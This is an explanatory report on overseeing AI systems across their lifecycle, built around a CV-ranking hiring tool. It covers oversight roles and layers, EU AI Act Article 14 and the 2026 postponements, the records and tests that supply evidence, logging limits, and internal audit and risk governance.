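# Oversight of AI systems across their lifecycle: who gathers the evidence, and what Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

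## What does it mean to oversee an AI system?

Overseeing an AI system means watching how it performs, judging that performance against a standard, and stepping in when it falls short. Some people do this while using the system, and others do it from outside. A recruiter who questions the score a program gave an applicant is overseeing that program, and so is a national authority that orders a faulty product off the market. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, makes part of this work a legal duty, but the duty will not apply before December 2027.

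An employer might buy a tool from a software firm to rank job applicants. The tool scores each CV from 0 to 100 against the job description, and a recruiter sees the applicants in order of score and chooses whom to interview. The firm trained the tool on several years of old applications and sells the same product to many employers. The tool might misread CVs in an unfamiliar layout or score people with career breaks too low, and a rejected applicant would have little chance of finding out why. Much of the difficulty of oversight arises because the employer, which meets some of the applicants, knows little about the tool, while the firm that knows how it works never meets them.

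### The loop and its three layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Twenty researchers from fields including computer science, psychology and law worked on this definition at and after a seminar in Germany in 2025. Under it, one or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law requires it. Because oversight must be deliberate, someone has to assign the role and train the person who fills it, so a recruiter does not become an overseer just by happening to notice an odd score.

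Oversight is a control loop with four steps: monitor, assess risk, decide, and intervene. In the hiring case, the recruiter monitors by reading the scores alongside the CVs. She finds a nurse with ten years' experience near the bottom of the list and assesses the risk. The tool has probably misread the CV, and a qualified person is about to lose an interview. She decides whether to act (doing nothing is also a decision). Then she intervenes by overriding the score, reporting the fault to the firm, or setting the tool aside for that vacancy. Her action changes the situation she is monitoring, and the loop starts again.

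Gaube and colleagues list the conditions that monitoring and intervention each require. For monitoring, the relevant cue must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervention, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and some useful action must be feasible in the time she has. A recruiter who sees the ranking without the CVs lacks the cues she needs to monitor it, however careful she is. If a recruiter spots the error but is not allowed to depart from the ranking, she lacks the authority to intervene.

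Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish three levels of oversight, from least to most demanding. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the overseer must pick out bad outputs from a system that appears to be working. In synergy, the overseer corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones unchanged, so that person and system together do better than either would alone.

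One person watching individual outputs cannot catch everything. Suppose the ranking tool scores women three points lower than equally qualified men. No single CV would reveal it. For this reason Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they do harm. The recruiter corrects one applicant's score.
- **Systemic oversight** looks at many outputs together and changes the system or the way people use it. A technician compares average scores between groups over a month and has the tool retrained.
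- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual obligations. A compliance officer decides whether the gap in scores amounts to discrimination and can have the tool switched off.

The layers depend on one another for information. Gaube and colleagues describe a hiring case in which software scores recorded interviews and poor sound quality causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English. The hiring manager can ignore a score based on a bad transcript, but only the technician can see whether bad transcripts cluster in one group, so they need to tell each other what they find. Writing down the roles also showed that two designated overseers might each leave the problem to the other. The researchers described roles this way for four fields, including air traffic control and insulin delivery. This is decent evidence that the framework can describe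 real arrangements, but nobody measured whether arrangements built on it prevent harm.

Human oversight means assigning people to watch a system in use, and all three layers consist of such people. In institutional oversight, organised bodies such as audit functions, outside evaluators and public authorities supervise both the system and the people around it. An auditor might test the ranking tool and also check whether the recruiter ever overrides it. The compliance officer's role is close to institutional oversight because she applies rules that come from outside, but she works within the employer's own arrangements.

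Researchers disagree about how far human oversight can substitute for institutional oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argued that rules allowing agencies to use an algorithm as long as a person oversees it create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies shift blame for harm to the operator. Green proposed shifting the emphasis of regulation from human to institutional oversight, rather than banning such algorithms. Gaube and colleagues share the worry about an "illusion of control" but keep the human overseer as one safeguard among several. The disagreement depends largely on how often overseers catch errors in practice.

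### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Writers on AI policy often describe a person's position as human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop or human-in-command. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote in 2019, name all three as ways to achieve oversight. People use these terms loosely, and many would call any manager who can override a hiring recommendation "in the loop".

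*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a sharper test based on what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the process produces no result until the person acts. If the hiring tool proposes a shortlist and no invitation goes out until the recruiter signs it, she is in the loop. With a human on the loop, the process finishes unless the person stops or changes it. If the tool automatically rejects everyone below 40 points after a day, and the recruiter can halt a rejection within that day, she is on the loop. The two set-ups can look alike on a screen, with the same list and buttons, but an inattentive recruiter stops hiring in the first and lets every error through in the second.

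Human-in-command means authority over the use of the system as a whole. The employer's head of personnel has this authority if she can decide whether to use the ranking tool, for which vacancies, and when to stop using it.

Baum and Laux also sort on-the-loop control by its timing. The recruiter who can halt a rejection acts synchronously, before the output takes effect. A manager who reads the system's logs (automatic records of events during its operation) every Friday acts asynchronously and can only improve later decisions. A head of personnel who sets a rule in advance that the tool may never reject anyone by itself exercises anticipatory control. For some systems, anticipatory control is the main kind available. A self-driving car brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene, so a person can influence that braking only through settings chosen beforehand.

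A mandatory signature is therefore a poor sign of oversight, since every shortlist may need the recruiter's click even if she checks nothing. Baum and Laux accordingly treat legally required human oversight as an on-the-loop role in which the person must also be prepared and able to intervene effectively. One person may hold both roles. The recruiter uses the ranking to do her job and is also supposed to catch its mistakes, so she has to doubt what she relies on. Baum and Laux regard this double role as a problem for designers to solve. They defend their vocabulary as a useful proposal, and other authors will continue to define the roles differently.

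### Five stages in a system's life

Many of the choices that decide whether the recruiter can oversee the hiring tool were made long before she saw it. The AI Act calls the two main parties the provider and the deployer. The *provider*, here the software firm, builds a system or commissions one, then brings it to market or puts it into use under its own name. The *deployer*, here the employer, uses the system under its own authority in the course of its work. An employer that built its own ranking tool and put it into use under its own name would be both.

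| Stage | What happens to the hiring tool | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The firm fixes the tool's purpose, chooses training data and decides what recruiters will see | Provider |
| Testing | Testers run the tool on applications it has not processed before and compare results between groups | Provider, its internal auditors, sometimes outside evaluators |
| Release | The firm completes the legal checks, writes instructions and sells the tool | Provider; for some other kinds of system, also an independent body that a state has designated |
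| Use | The employer ranks real applicants, the recruiter monitors and overrides, and the firm collects reports of faults | Deployer, overseers, provider, public authorities |
| Change or retirement | The firm retrains or withdraws the tool, or the employer stops using it | Provider and deployer, sometimes on an authority's order |

Some boundaries between stages have legal effect, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. "Placing on the market" means making a system available in the EU for the first time. Research, development and testing before that point fall outside the Act, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. After release, the provider must keep collecting and reviewing experience from use, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. A "substantial modification" is a later change that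 the provider did not plan for in its original legal checks and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, such a change can require a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a system meets the Act's requirements. This in effect returns the system to the testing stage. A system can be retired by withdrawal, which stops further supply, or by recall, which takes back or disables copies that deployers already have.

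The stages overlap more than a table can show. Baum and Laux point out that the deployer has its own cycle, nested inside the provider's. The employer sets up the tool, uses it for a season, inspects the results and adjusts the settings, all while the provider considers the product to be in use.

### The AI Act and its timetable

The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024 and imposes greater duties on riskier AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four tiers. The first covers nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The second covers high-risk systems, which may go on sale only if they meet a list of requirements. The third covers systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are talking to a machine. The fourth covers all other systems, which have no obligations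 under the Act. While preparing its proposal, the Commission expected about 85% of AI systems to fall into this last group.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and access to essential services, with specific uses under each. Annex I lists EU product laws, for example on medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside check. The Commission gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of high-risk AI, so the ranking tool falls under Annex III. Before selling it, the firm will need a risk management system, controls on data quality, logging, instructions for the employer, an entry in an EU database, and a design that allows human oversight.

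The firm almost certainly could not avoid the high-risk classification by saying that a recruiter makes the final choice. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes draft Commission guidelines under which human involvement does not in itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The Commission had not adopted the final version by late November 2026. There is an exception for systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but it never covers profiling, and scoring people on their suitability for a job very likely counts as profiling.

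The requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, do not apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them only weeks before that date. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, they apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The lawmakers said they postponed the requirements because both the technical standards for compliance and the national authorities that would supervise companies were late. The new dates are fixed and do not depend on whether the standards are ready.

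Other parts of the Act already apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives February 2025 as the start date for the first prohibitions, August 2025 for the rules on general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many different tasks), and August 2026 for the transparency rules. A new prohibition on AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent, and on child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.

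### Systems already on the market

If a hiring tool is on sale before December 2027, the Act applies to its operators, both provider and deployer, only if the tool's design changes significantly from that date on, under the amended Article 111(2). The Act's outright prohibitions apply regardless, as does other law, including the EU's data protection rules on decisions based solely on automated processing.

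The exemption applies to a system's type and model. In a recital to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council explain that one lawful sale before the date is enough to cover later copies of the same model, as long as the design stays the same. If the software firm sells its first copy in November 2027, another employer could buy the same tool in 2031, and neither company would have to meet the high-risk duties. If a system is intended for use by public authorities, however, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the exemption would otherwise apply. The later date of 31 December 2030 applies to components of certain large EU databases and IT systems, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) correctly states, but the European Commission's question-and-answer page still gives it for public authorities.

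Critics object that the rule leaves many systems outside the Act for good. Soares (2026) reported their objections in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, published in April before the amendment passed. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said that hiring software on the market before December 2027, for example, "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless somebody substantially alters it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned of an incentive to launch the riskiest products early, since those carry the most obligations. Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory expected that a large share of high-risk systems would never have to comply.

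The critics are right about the wording of the law. The adopted text kept the exemption, and for private employers it has no end date. Its practical effect is harder to judge, and none of the critics offers a count. Software changes often, and a firm that redesigns its ranking tool in 2029 will have to meet the full requirements. But a firm could also leave an old design unchanged to avoid them, which would be bad for applicants if that design is flawed. It is also unclear what counts as a significant change. The nearest defined term, substantial modification, depends on what the provider foresaw in its first conformity assessment, and a tool from before the deadline may never have had one. Retraining the same model on a new year's applications might or might not count. An employer looking to buy such a tool in 2028 would therefore have to ask the firm when it first sold that model and what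 it has changed since.

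## What evidence can be gathered at each stage of a system's life?

An employer can't find out when a firm first sold its ranking tool, or what the firm has changed since, unless somebody kept a record. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires providers and deployers to create records at every stage. The table lists the main records, based on Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the Act.

| Evidence | Article | Who makes it, and when | What it can prove about the hiring tool |
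|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management file | 9 | Provider, from design onwards | Which risks the firm considered and which it accepted |
| Data documentation | 10 | Provider, during design | Where the old applications came from and how the firm looked for bias |
| Accuracy and robustness tests | 9, 15 | Provider, before release | How often the tool failed on the test cases |
| Technical documentation | 11 | Provider, before release, with later updates | What the firm built and why it believes the tool complies |
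| Instructions for use | 13 | Provider, at release | What the firm told the employer about limits and known failures |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | 27 | Some deployers, before first use | Which harms the deployer foresaw |
| Logs | 12 | The system itself, during use | What the tool did and when |
| Post-market monitoring | 72 | Provider, during use | Whether the tool still performs as it did in testing |
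| Serious incident report | 73 | Provider, after a harm | What went wrong and what the firm did about it |

### Records from before the first applicant

Article 9 describes risk management as a process that continues throughout the system's life. The firm identifies reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimates how serious they are in both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and takes measures against them. Somebody must then judge the remaining risk acceptable, but the Act sets no numerical threshold. The resulting file can show that the firm considered applicants with career breaks and what it did for them, but it won't include risks nobody thought of.

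The file is much more useful as evidence because the firm must test the tool against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set beforehand. If a dated entry sets the threshold at no more than 1% of CVs misread, a later result of 3% is clearly a failure, and the firm cannot raise the threshold unnoticed.

Article 10 requires the firm to attend to where the data came from, how staff cleaned and labelled them, what gaps they contain, and what they are supposed to measure. The last point matters a great deal in hiring, because old applications show whom employers invited to interview, not necessarily who would have done the job well. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the people employers will use the tool on.

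The 2026 amendments let more organisations use sensitive data to look for bias. Checking for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law allows only in narrow cases. The original Article 10(5) made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The amending law replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, which extends the exception to deployers and the providers of other AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in a recital that a deployer's own actions can also cause bias. An employer may therefore test its shortlists for ethnic bias where this is strictly necessary and no other data, such as synthetic data, would do. It may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else, so it could send the firm a finding but not the underlying records. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, adds that deployers have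 no duty to look for bias.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, again without giving a figure, and the firm must declare the level and the metric in its instructions. The tool must also withstand faults and manipulation, such as an applicant hiding keywords in white text. Since the amendments, a system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

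The technical documentation under Article 11 brings this material together. The firm writes it before the first sale, updates it, and keeps it available to national authorities for ten years after release. Small and medium-sized firms may give the required details on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up. The amendments extended this option to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies. Notified bodies, the independent organisations that states designate to assess conformity, must accept the form. Outsiders will learn less from the form than from the full documentation, and how much less depends on how the Commission designs it.

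Under Article 13, the instructions for use must describe what accuracy the employer can expect, what might lower it, which kinds of input the tool can handle and how to collect and read its logs. They need to include results for particular groups only "when appropriate", so an employer should check whether its copy has any. The instructions are also evidence of what the firm and the employer knew. If they warn that the tool misreads two-column CVs and the employer uses it on them anyway, the firm has a reasonable defence, and the employer's decision is hard to justify.

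Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A city council that used the tool to rank applicants would have to do an assessment. An ordinary private employer would not, though data protection law may require a similar one. The council must describe how it will use the tool, which groups the tool could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what will happen if harm occurs. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Since the amendments, it may refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating it, and the AI Office must supply a questionnaire. Because the assessment is made before the tool is used, only evidence from use can show whether its predictions were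 right.

### Controls and tests

A tool could work badly even if all of these documents were in order. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why. It splits the Act's requirements into smaller parts, matches each part with ways of verifying it, and labels every method as a control or a test. A control is a safeguard in the process, such as a written procedure or a named person in charge, and an evaluator checks whether it is present. A test measures how the system behaves under specified conditions, and so whether it works.

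Suppose the recruiter has a button that halts automatic rejections. An evaluator verifies a control when she confirms that the button exists and that a procedure specifies who may press it. She runs a test when she feeds in 50 wrongful rejections, presses the button each time, and counts how many rejection emails still go out. Buscemi and colleagues rightly regard verifying controls and running tests as complementary. A test result goes out of date unless someone is responsible for repeating the test, and a procedure is of little use if the button fails.

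The balance between tests and controls varies by requirement. For technical robustness, five of the seven methods are tests, including stress tests and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. For human oversight, all seven are controls, including a manual override, supervision arrangements, and audit trails. An evaluator could confirm that all seven are in place without learning whether a recruiter ever catches a bad score, although experiments can measure that.

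The labels may also make the evidence look stronger than it is. For the stress testing entry in the mapping, an evaluator assesses whether the system has been through extreme loads or unusual cases. If she only finds a stress-test report in the file, she has verified a control. To have test evidence, she needs the results, including the conditions, the number of cases and the number of failures. Buscemi and colleagues say their mapping is neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, so an authority could reasonably ask for more tests than it lists.

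### What 300 clean results prove

A short calculation shows the limits of even a good test result. An error here means a misreading, such as the wrong number of years of experience, which a tester can check against the CV. It is much harder to say whether a score of 62 is correct. The firm runs 300 CVs through the tool and finds no errors.

The true error rate may still be above zero. If it is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is (1 − p)^300. The upper limit is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

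(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n after n clean cases, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean cases. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

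The calculation assumes that the test CVs are a random sample of the CVs the tool will meet. Suppose instead that all 300 had a plain single-column layout. The tool misreads 0.2% of such CVs but 20% of those with two columns. A clean test is then unsurprising, since it happens about 55% of the time (0.998^300). Now an employer uses the tool to hire designers, and a quarter of the applicants send two-column CVs:

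0.75 × 0.2% + 0.25 × 20% = 5.15%

The tool misreads about 103 of 2,000 applicants, an error rate five times the limit that the firm calculated. The firm's arithmetic was correct, but it applied to a different group of people.

Adding a few unusual CVs to the test barely helps. If three of them had two columns and the tool read all three correctly, the 95% upper limit on the error rate for that layout would still be 63%. The firm would need about 300 two-column CVs, all read correctly, to bring the limit down to 1%. The cases must also be independent. Ten versions of each of 30 people's CVs make 300 files, but they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent cases, for which the limit is almost 10%.

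Applicants can also change after a test, even if it was representative at the time. *Drift* is a change in the data a system receives, or in the relation between that data and the right answers. The first of two steps in monitoring for drift is to compare current inputs with the test set on features such as layout, language and length. This doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a computer can do it every day. If the share of two-column CVs rose from none to a quarter, that would be a clear warning, but the firm still wouldn't know how many errors the tool makes.

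The firm then has to measure errors again by having a person check the tool's readings against a random sample of current CVs. If the true error rate is 5.15%, a sample of 60 would contain at least one error about 96% of the time, and a sample of 300 would contain about 15 errors on average. The firm can then repair the tool or tell employers not to use it on that layout. Buscemi and colleagues class drift detection as a test, and their description covers both monitoring inputs and evaluating behaviour.

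Some drift does not show in the inputs. A hospital may start to need nurses with different skills while the CVs it receives look the same. Job performance would reveal only part of the problem, because the hospital sees the work of the people it hires but never learns about the good nurses at the bottom of the ranking. A useful sample must therefore include rejected applicants, with people judging their CVs afresh.

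### What logs can and cannot show

Much of the data for this monitoring comes from logs. Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, carry out post-market monitoring, and follow the system's operation in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from a distance. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For a hiring tool, the firm largely decides what to log.

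Both the firm and the employer must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different period. If the tool runs on the firm's servers, the employer may have no logs. The six-month minimum is much shorter than the ten years required for technical documentation. An applicant who learns in November that a tool rejected her in February could find that the logs of how it handled her application are gone, even though the documents describing the tool still exist.

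A technical standard should eventually give firms more guidance. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the European standards bodies, includes a draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, that went out for comment in May 2026. It applies to every sector and mainly addresses providers. It groups the events to log by purpose:

- events that help to analyse hazardous situations
- events that may indicate a substantial modification
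- events for post-market monitoring
- events that help the deployer monitor the system

The draft sets rules for deciding which events belong in each group and requires firms to reassess their choice continually. Other parts cover storage, protection of the logs and privacy. The draft adds requirements for face recognition and similar systems that follow the Act's minimum list.

The draft carries a warning that it may change and is not yet a European Standard. Following it gives a firm no legal advantage until the EU publishes a reference to the final version in its Official Journal. After that, authorities would presume that a firm following the standard meets the requirements it covers. Most of the related standards were still in preparation in May 2026, and three drafts, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, were open for comment, according to Data Protection Report's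 *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

Even a complete log that nobody has altered can leave a legal question open. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues this for AI agents, which choose their own sequence of actions, but the reasoning also applies to a hiring tool:

1. Some legal questions have a yes-or-no answer that depends on particular events. One example is whether a person could have stopped a certain decision.
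2. A record answers such a question only if some procedure leads from its contents to the right answer.
3. A bare log shows that an action happened, when it happened, and whether the system's permissions allowed it.
4. The answer often depends on other facts, such as who had the authority to intervene and for how long.
5. The record therefore needs two additions: labels that connect events to legal categories, and the relations between events on which the answer turns.
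6. So a system can meet the logging duty in Article 12 and still leave no evidence that effective oversight under Article 14 was possible.

Janssen gives the example of two agents in one company. One reads confidential documents about a deal, and the other sends messages to the trading desk. The company permits both actions. A breach occurs only if information from the documents reaches the messages, and a list of separate actions does not show whether that happened.

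Steps 2 to 4 of the argument hold for the hiring tool. Suppose the log records that the tool gave an application 31 points at 14:02 on 3 March, and that the system sent a rejection a day later. The recruiter might have been at her desk all day with a working halt button, or she might have been on leave while nobody else had authority to act. The log would be the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether a person could have intervened.

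Step 6 needs more care, because an investigator would rarely have only the log. The staff rota would show that the recruiter was away, and the permission settings would show who else could press the button. Janssen's argument shows that the log is not enough by itself, but not that nobody can make the finding. Janssen also requires a procedure that reliably gives the true answer, whereas courts often decide on what is probable. If the log shows that the recruiter halted 12 other rejections that afternoon, she very likely could have halted this one. Janssen allows a bare log only to "raise a suspicion", which seems too little in such a case.

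The argument may also be trivial, since a record obviously cannot settle facts it leaves out. Janssen accepts that it would be trivial if the logs in use already contained the labels and relations. A planned experiment will test this by giving one expert panel a bare log, a second the log with links between events, and a third the log with both links and legal labels. If the first panel does as well as the third, Janssen's criterion is false or trivial for that setting. The experiment has not yet produced results.

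The practical advice is sound even without them. The firm could have the tool record who was on oversight duty, whether that person could halt a rejection, and how long they had to do so. Recording this takes little effort at the time, and the facts are hard to reconstruct two years later. Janssen points out that such entries can still be false or incomplete.

The argument does not cover discrimination, because discrimination is a property of many decisions taken together. A plain log is more useful here, since several thousand logged scores give an analyst most of what she needs to find a gap between women and men. She still needs each applicant's sex and some independent measure of qualification, and Article 12 does not expressly require a hiring tool to log either.

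### Monitoring and incident reports after release

Article 72 requires the firm's post-market monitoring to be active and systematic for as long as the tool is in use. The firm can draw on more cases than any one employer. An employer that receives ten two-column CVs a year will probably not notice a pattern, but a firm with 200 such customers could examine 2,000. But the firm depends on its customers for much of this information. Employers must monitor the tool according to the instructions and inform the firm "where relevant", which gives them some discretion over what to report.

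The firm has to set out its approach in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The original Act told the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The amendments replaced this with a duty to issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The high-risk requirements start to apply to providers of hiring tools three months after that deadline.

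Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A hiring tool is most likely to cause the last of these, usually through discrimination. The firm must report to the market surveillance authority as soon as it establishes that the tool caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The firm may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. An employer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the firm and then the authority.

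The firm must also investigate. Until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the tool in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For instance, it could not retrain the tool and leave investigators with only the repaired version. Since the amendments, providers of systems that the AI Office supervises report to that office instead.

In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on these reports, along with a form. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy. Under the Act, these count as serious incidents only if they lead to one of the listed harms.

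It is not entirely clear when the reporting duty starts. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, and the amendments did not postpone that article. However, they did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the reporting duty depends on those rules. Providers of hiring tools will therefore probably not have to file reports before December 2027, though a court might disagree.

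Reporting works best for harms that somebody notices, because the 15-day reporting period starts only when the firm or the employer becomes aware of the incident. A patient's death is hard to miss, but people will notice a gap between women's and men's scores only if someone compares them.

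## Which bodies inside an organisation can check its own AI?

Several people at the firm that sells the ranking tool could compare women's scores with men's, including the engineers who built the tool, a compliance officer and an internal auditor. The firm has to decide who will do it. Banks and other listed companies usually assign different people to take risks, monitor them, and check that the monitoring works. The EU has written a similar division into a voluntary code for developers of the most capable AI models.

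### Four responsibilities

Developers of general-purpose models can sign the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Commitment 8 requires each signatory to define four responsibilities for managing systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. The Code doesn't cover makers of hiring tools, but they could divide the work in the same way.

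| Responsibility | Typical holder under the Code | Evidence that the holder could create about the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership: managing the risk and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, with operational managers below them | Test results, repairs, reasons for each release |
| Support and monitoring: helping the owners and challenging them | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Risk assessments, written objections to a release |
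| Assurance: telling the board whether the risk management is adequate | A head of internal audit, with an audit team and outside help "as appropriate" | Audit reports, lists of faults that nobody has fixed |
| Oversight: supervising all of this work | A committee of the board, or another independent body | Minutes, decisions, follow-up questions |

Suppose the head of product wants to release a new version of an AI system in March, and the risk officer finds that it scores women three points too low. The risk officer does not run products, so she can object without delaying her own work. If the head of product releases it anyway, the auditor can find the objection in the records and report it to the board.

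A signatory that adopts the whole arrangement, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have met this part of the commitment. In smaller companies, one board member may take on the oversight, and the board may review the risk management periodically instead of relying on an audit team.

In October 2026 DG CONNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of the commitment. It focuses on the division of responsibilities, as the part most in need of clarification, and includes a detailed checklist for dividing them. The analysis draws on the wording of the Code, related law, the purpose of the commitment and best practice in other safety-critical industries. It also notes that companies must describe the division in their safety framework, the document that explains how they manage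 systemic risk. The AI Office can therefore see who is supposed to hold each responsibility.

Each holder must also have suitable staff, money, information and computing power. An auditor without enough computing power to run the model can't repeat a test.

The division closely resembles the Three Lines Model, a common way for companies to manage risk. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that in this model the people who deliver products are responsible for the risk, specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors report to the board. The auditors examine senior management's work and are organisationally independent of it.

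### What each body does

*Test teams and red teams* usually work for the people who are responsible for the risk. They produce the most direct evidence about the tool, such as error rates and successful attacks. But if the head of product decides what they test and when they stop, their results may leave out inconvenient cases.

*Risk and compliance staff* keep the risk file, work out which legal duties apply and record who approved what. Their records can show that someone knew about a problem before release.

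*Data protection officers* have unusually strong legal protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires many organisations to appoint one. Under its Article 38, the employer may not tell the officer how to do the job or dismiss her for doing it, and she reports directly to the highest level of management. At the hiring firm, she would advise on the data protection impact assessment and on whether the firm may use data on ethnicity to look for bias. Her remit is limited to personal data.

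*Ethics and safety boards* vary widely in their power. CSIRO's *Independent Oversight*, guidance from Australia's national science agency, describes a strong form, in which outside experts without conflicts of interest review plans, monitor the system continuously and analyse failures and near misses. Many boards only advise. The British government's digital service, for example, set up an advisory panel that first met in March 2026, with members from the public sector, industry, universities and civil society. Tennison (2026), who chairs the panel, writes in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* that it is a pilot that can advise individual projects, ministers and the service's own AI team. The panel has noticed that public bodies often lack sample queries with correct answers for testing a chatbot. A project team could presumably ignore the panel's advice.

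Formal authority also does not guarantee that a body can check its organisation's AI. Mondaq's *The Difference Between An AI Control And A Description Of One* gives the example of a committee that has authority over high-risk AI but learns of each system only after people have started using it. The committee's founding document would not reveal this problem. Better evidence would be dated minutes showing that the committee saw a system before release and, at least once, sent one back.

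*Incident reviewers* work out what went wrong after a failure. Under Commitment 9 of the Code, signatories record the chain of events, the harm, the root cause and any related patterns, including near misses, and keep the records for at least five years. A reviewer at the hiring firm might trace one nurse's rejection to a misread two-column CV and then search for other applicants whose CVs have the same layout.

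*Channels for raising concerns* let staff report problems that the official records leave out. An engineer may know that her manager cancelled a bias test. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include channels that people use, and no retaliation against those who give authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. If nobody reports anything, staff might have no concerns or might be afraid to report them. Anonymous surveys, another of the Code's examples, can help to distinguish the two.

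### Internal audit, step by step

People use "internal audit" in two senses. In the looser one, it means any audit by people who belong to the organisation. Raji, Smart and colleagues set out an influential procedure of this kind in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), for checking a single AI system before release. It has five stages, which on the ranking tool might go like this:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the tool is for and whom it could harm, such as women or people with career breaks.
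2. **Mapping.** They find out who built the tool, who will use it and who has a stake in it, and interview some of these people.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the documents about the data and the model, and note what is missing.
4. **Testing.** They run their own tests, for example with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's stated principles, and draw up a report and a plan for reducing the risks.

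Schuett uses "internal audit" in its narrower corporate governance sense, meaning a permanent team that examines how well the whole company manages risk. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) adapts this kind of audit to developers of the most advanced models. The auditors first study the organisation and assess its risks. They then list everything they could audit and choose what to examine in the coming months. The board approves the plan, and the auditors carry it out and report.

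At the hiring firm, such a team would ask whether anybody ran the test with paired CVs, who saw the result, and whether a bad result has ever delayed a release. It might never run the test itself. A company needs both kinds of audit, for much the same reason it needs both tests and controls.

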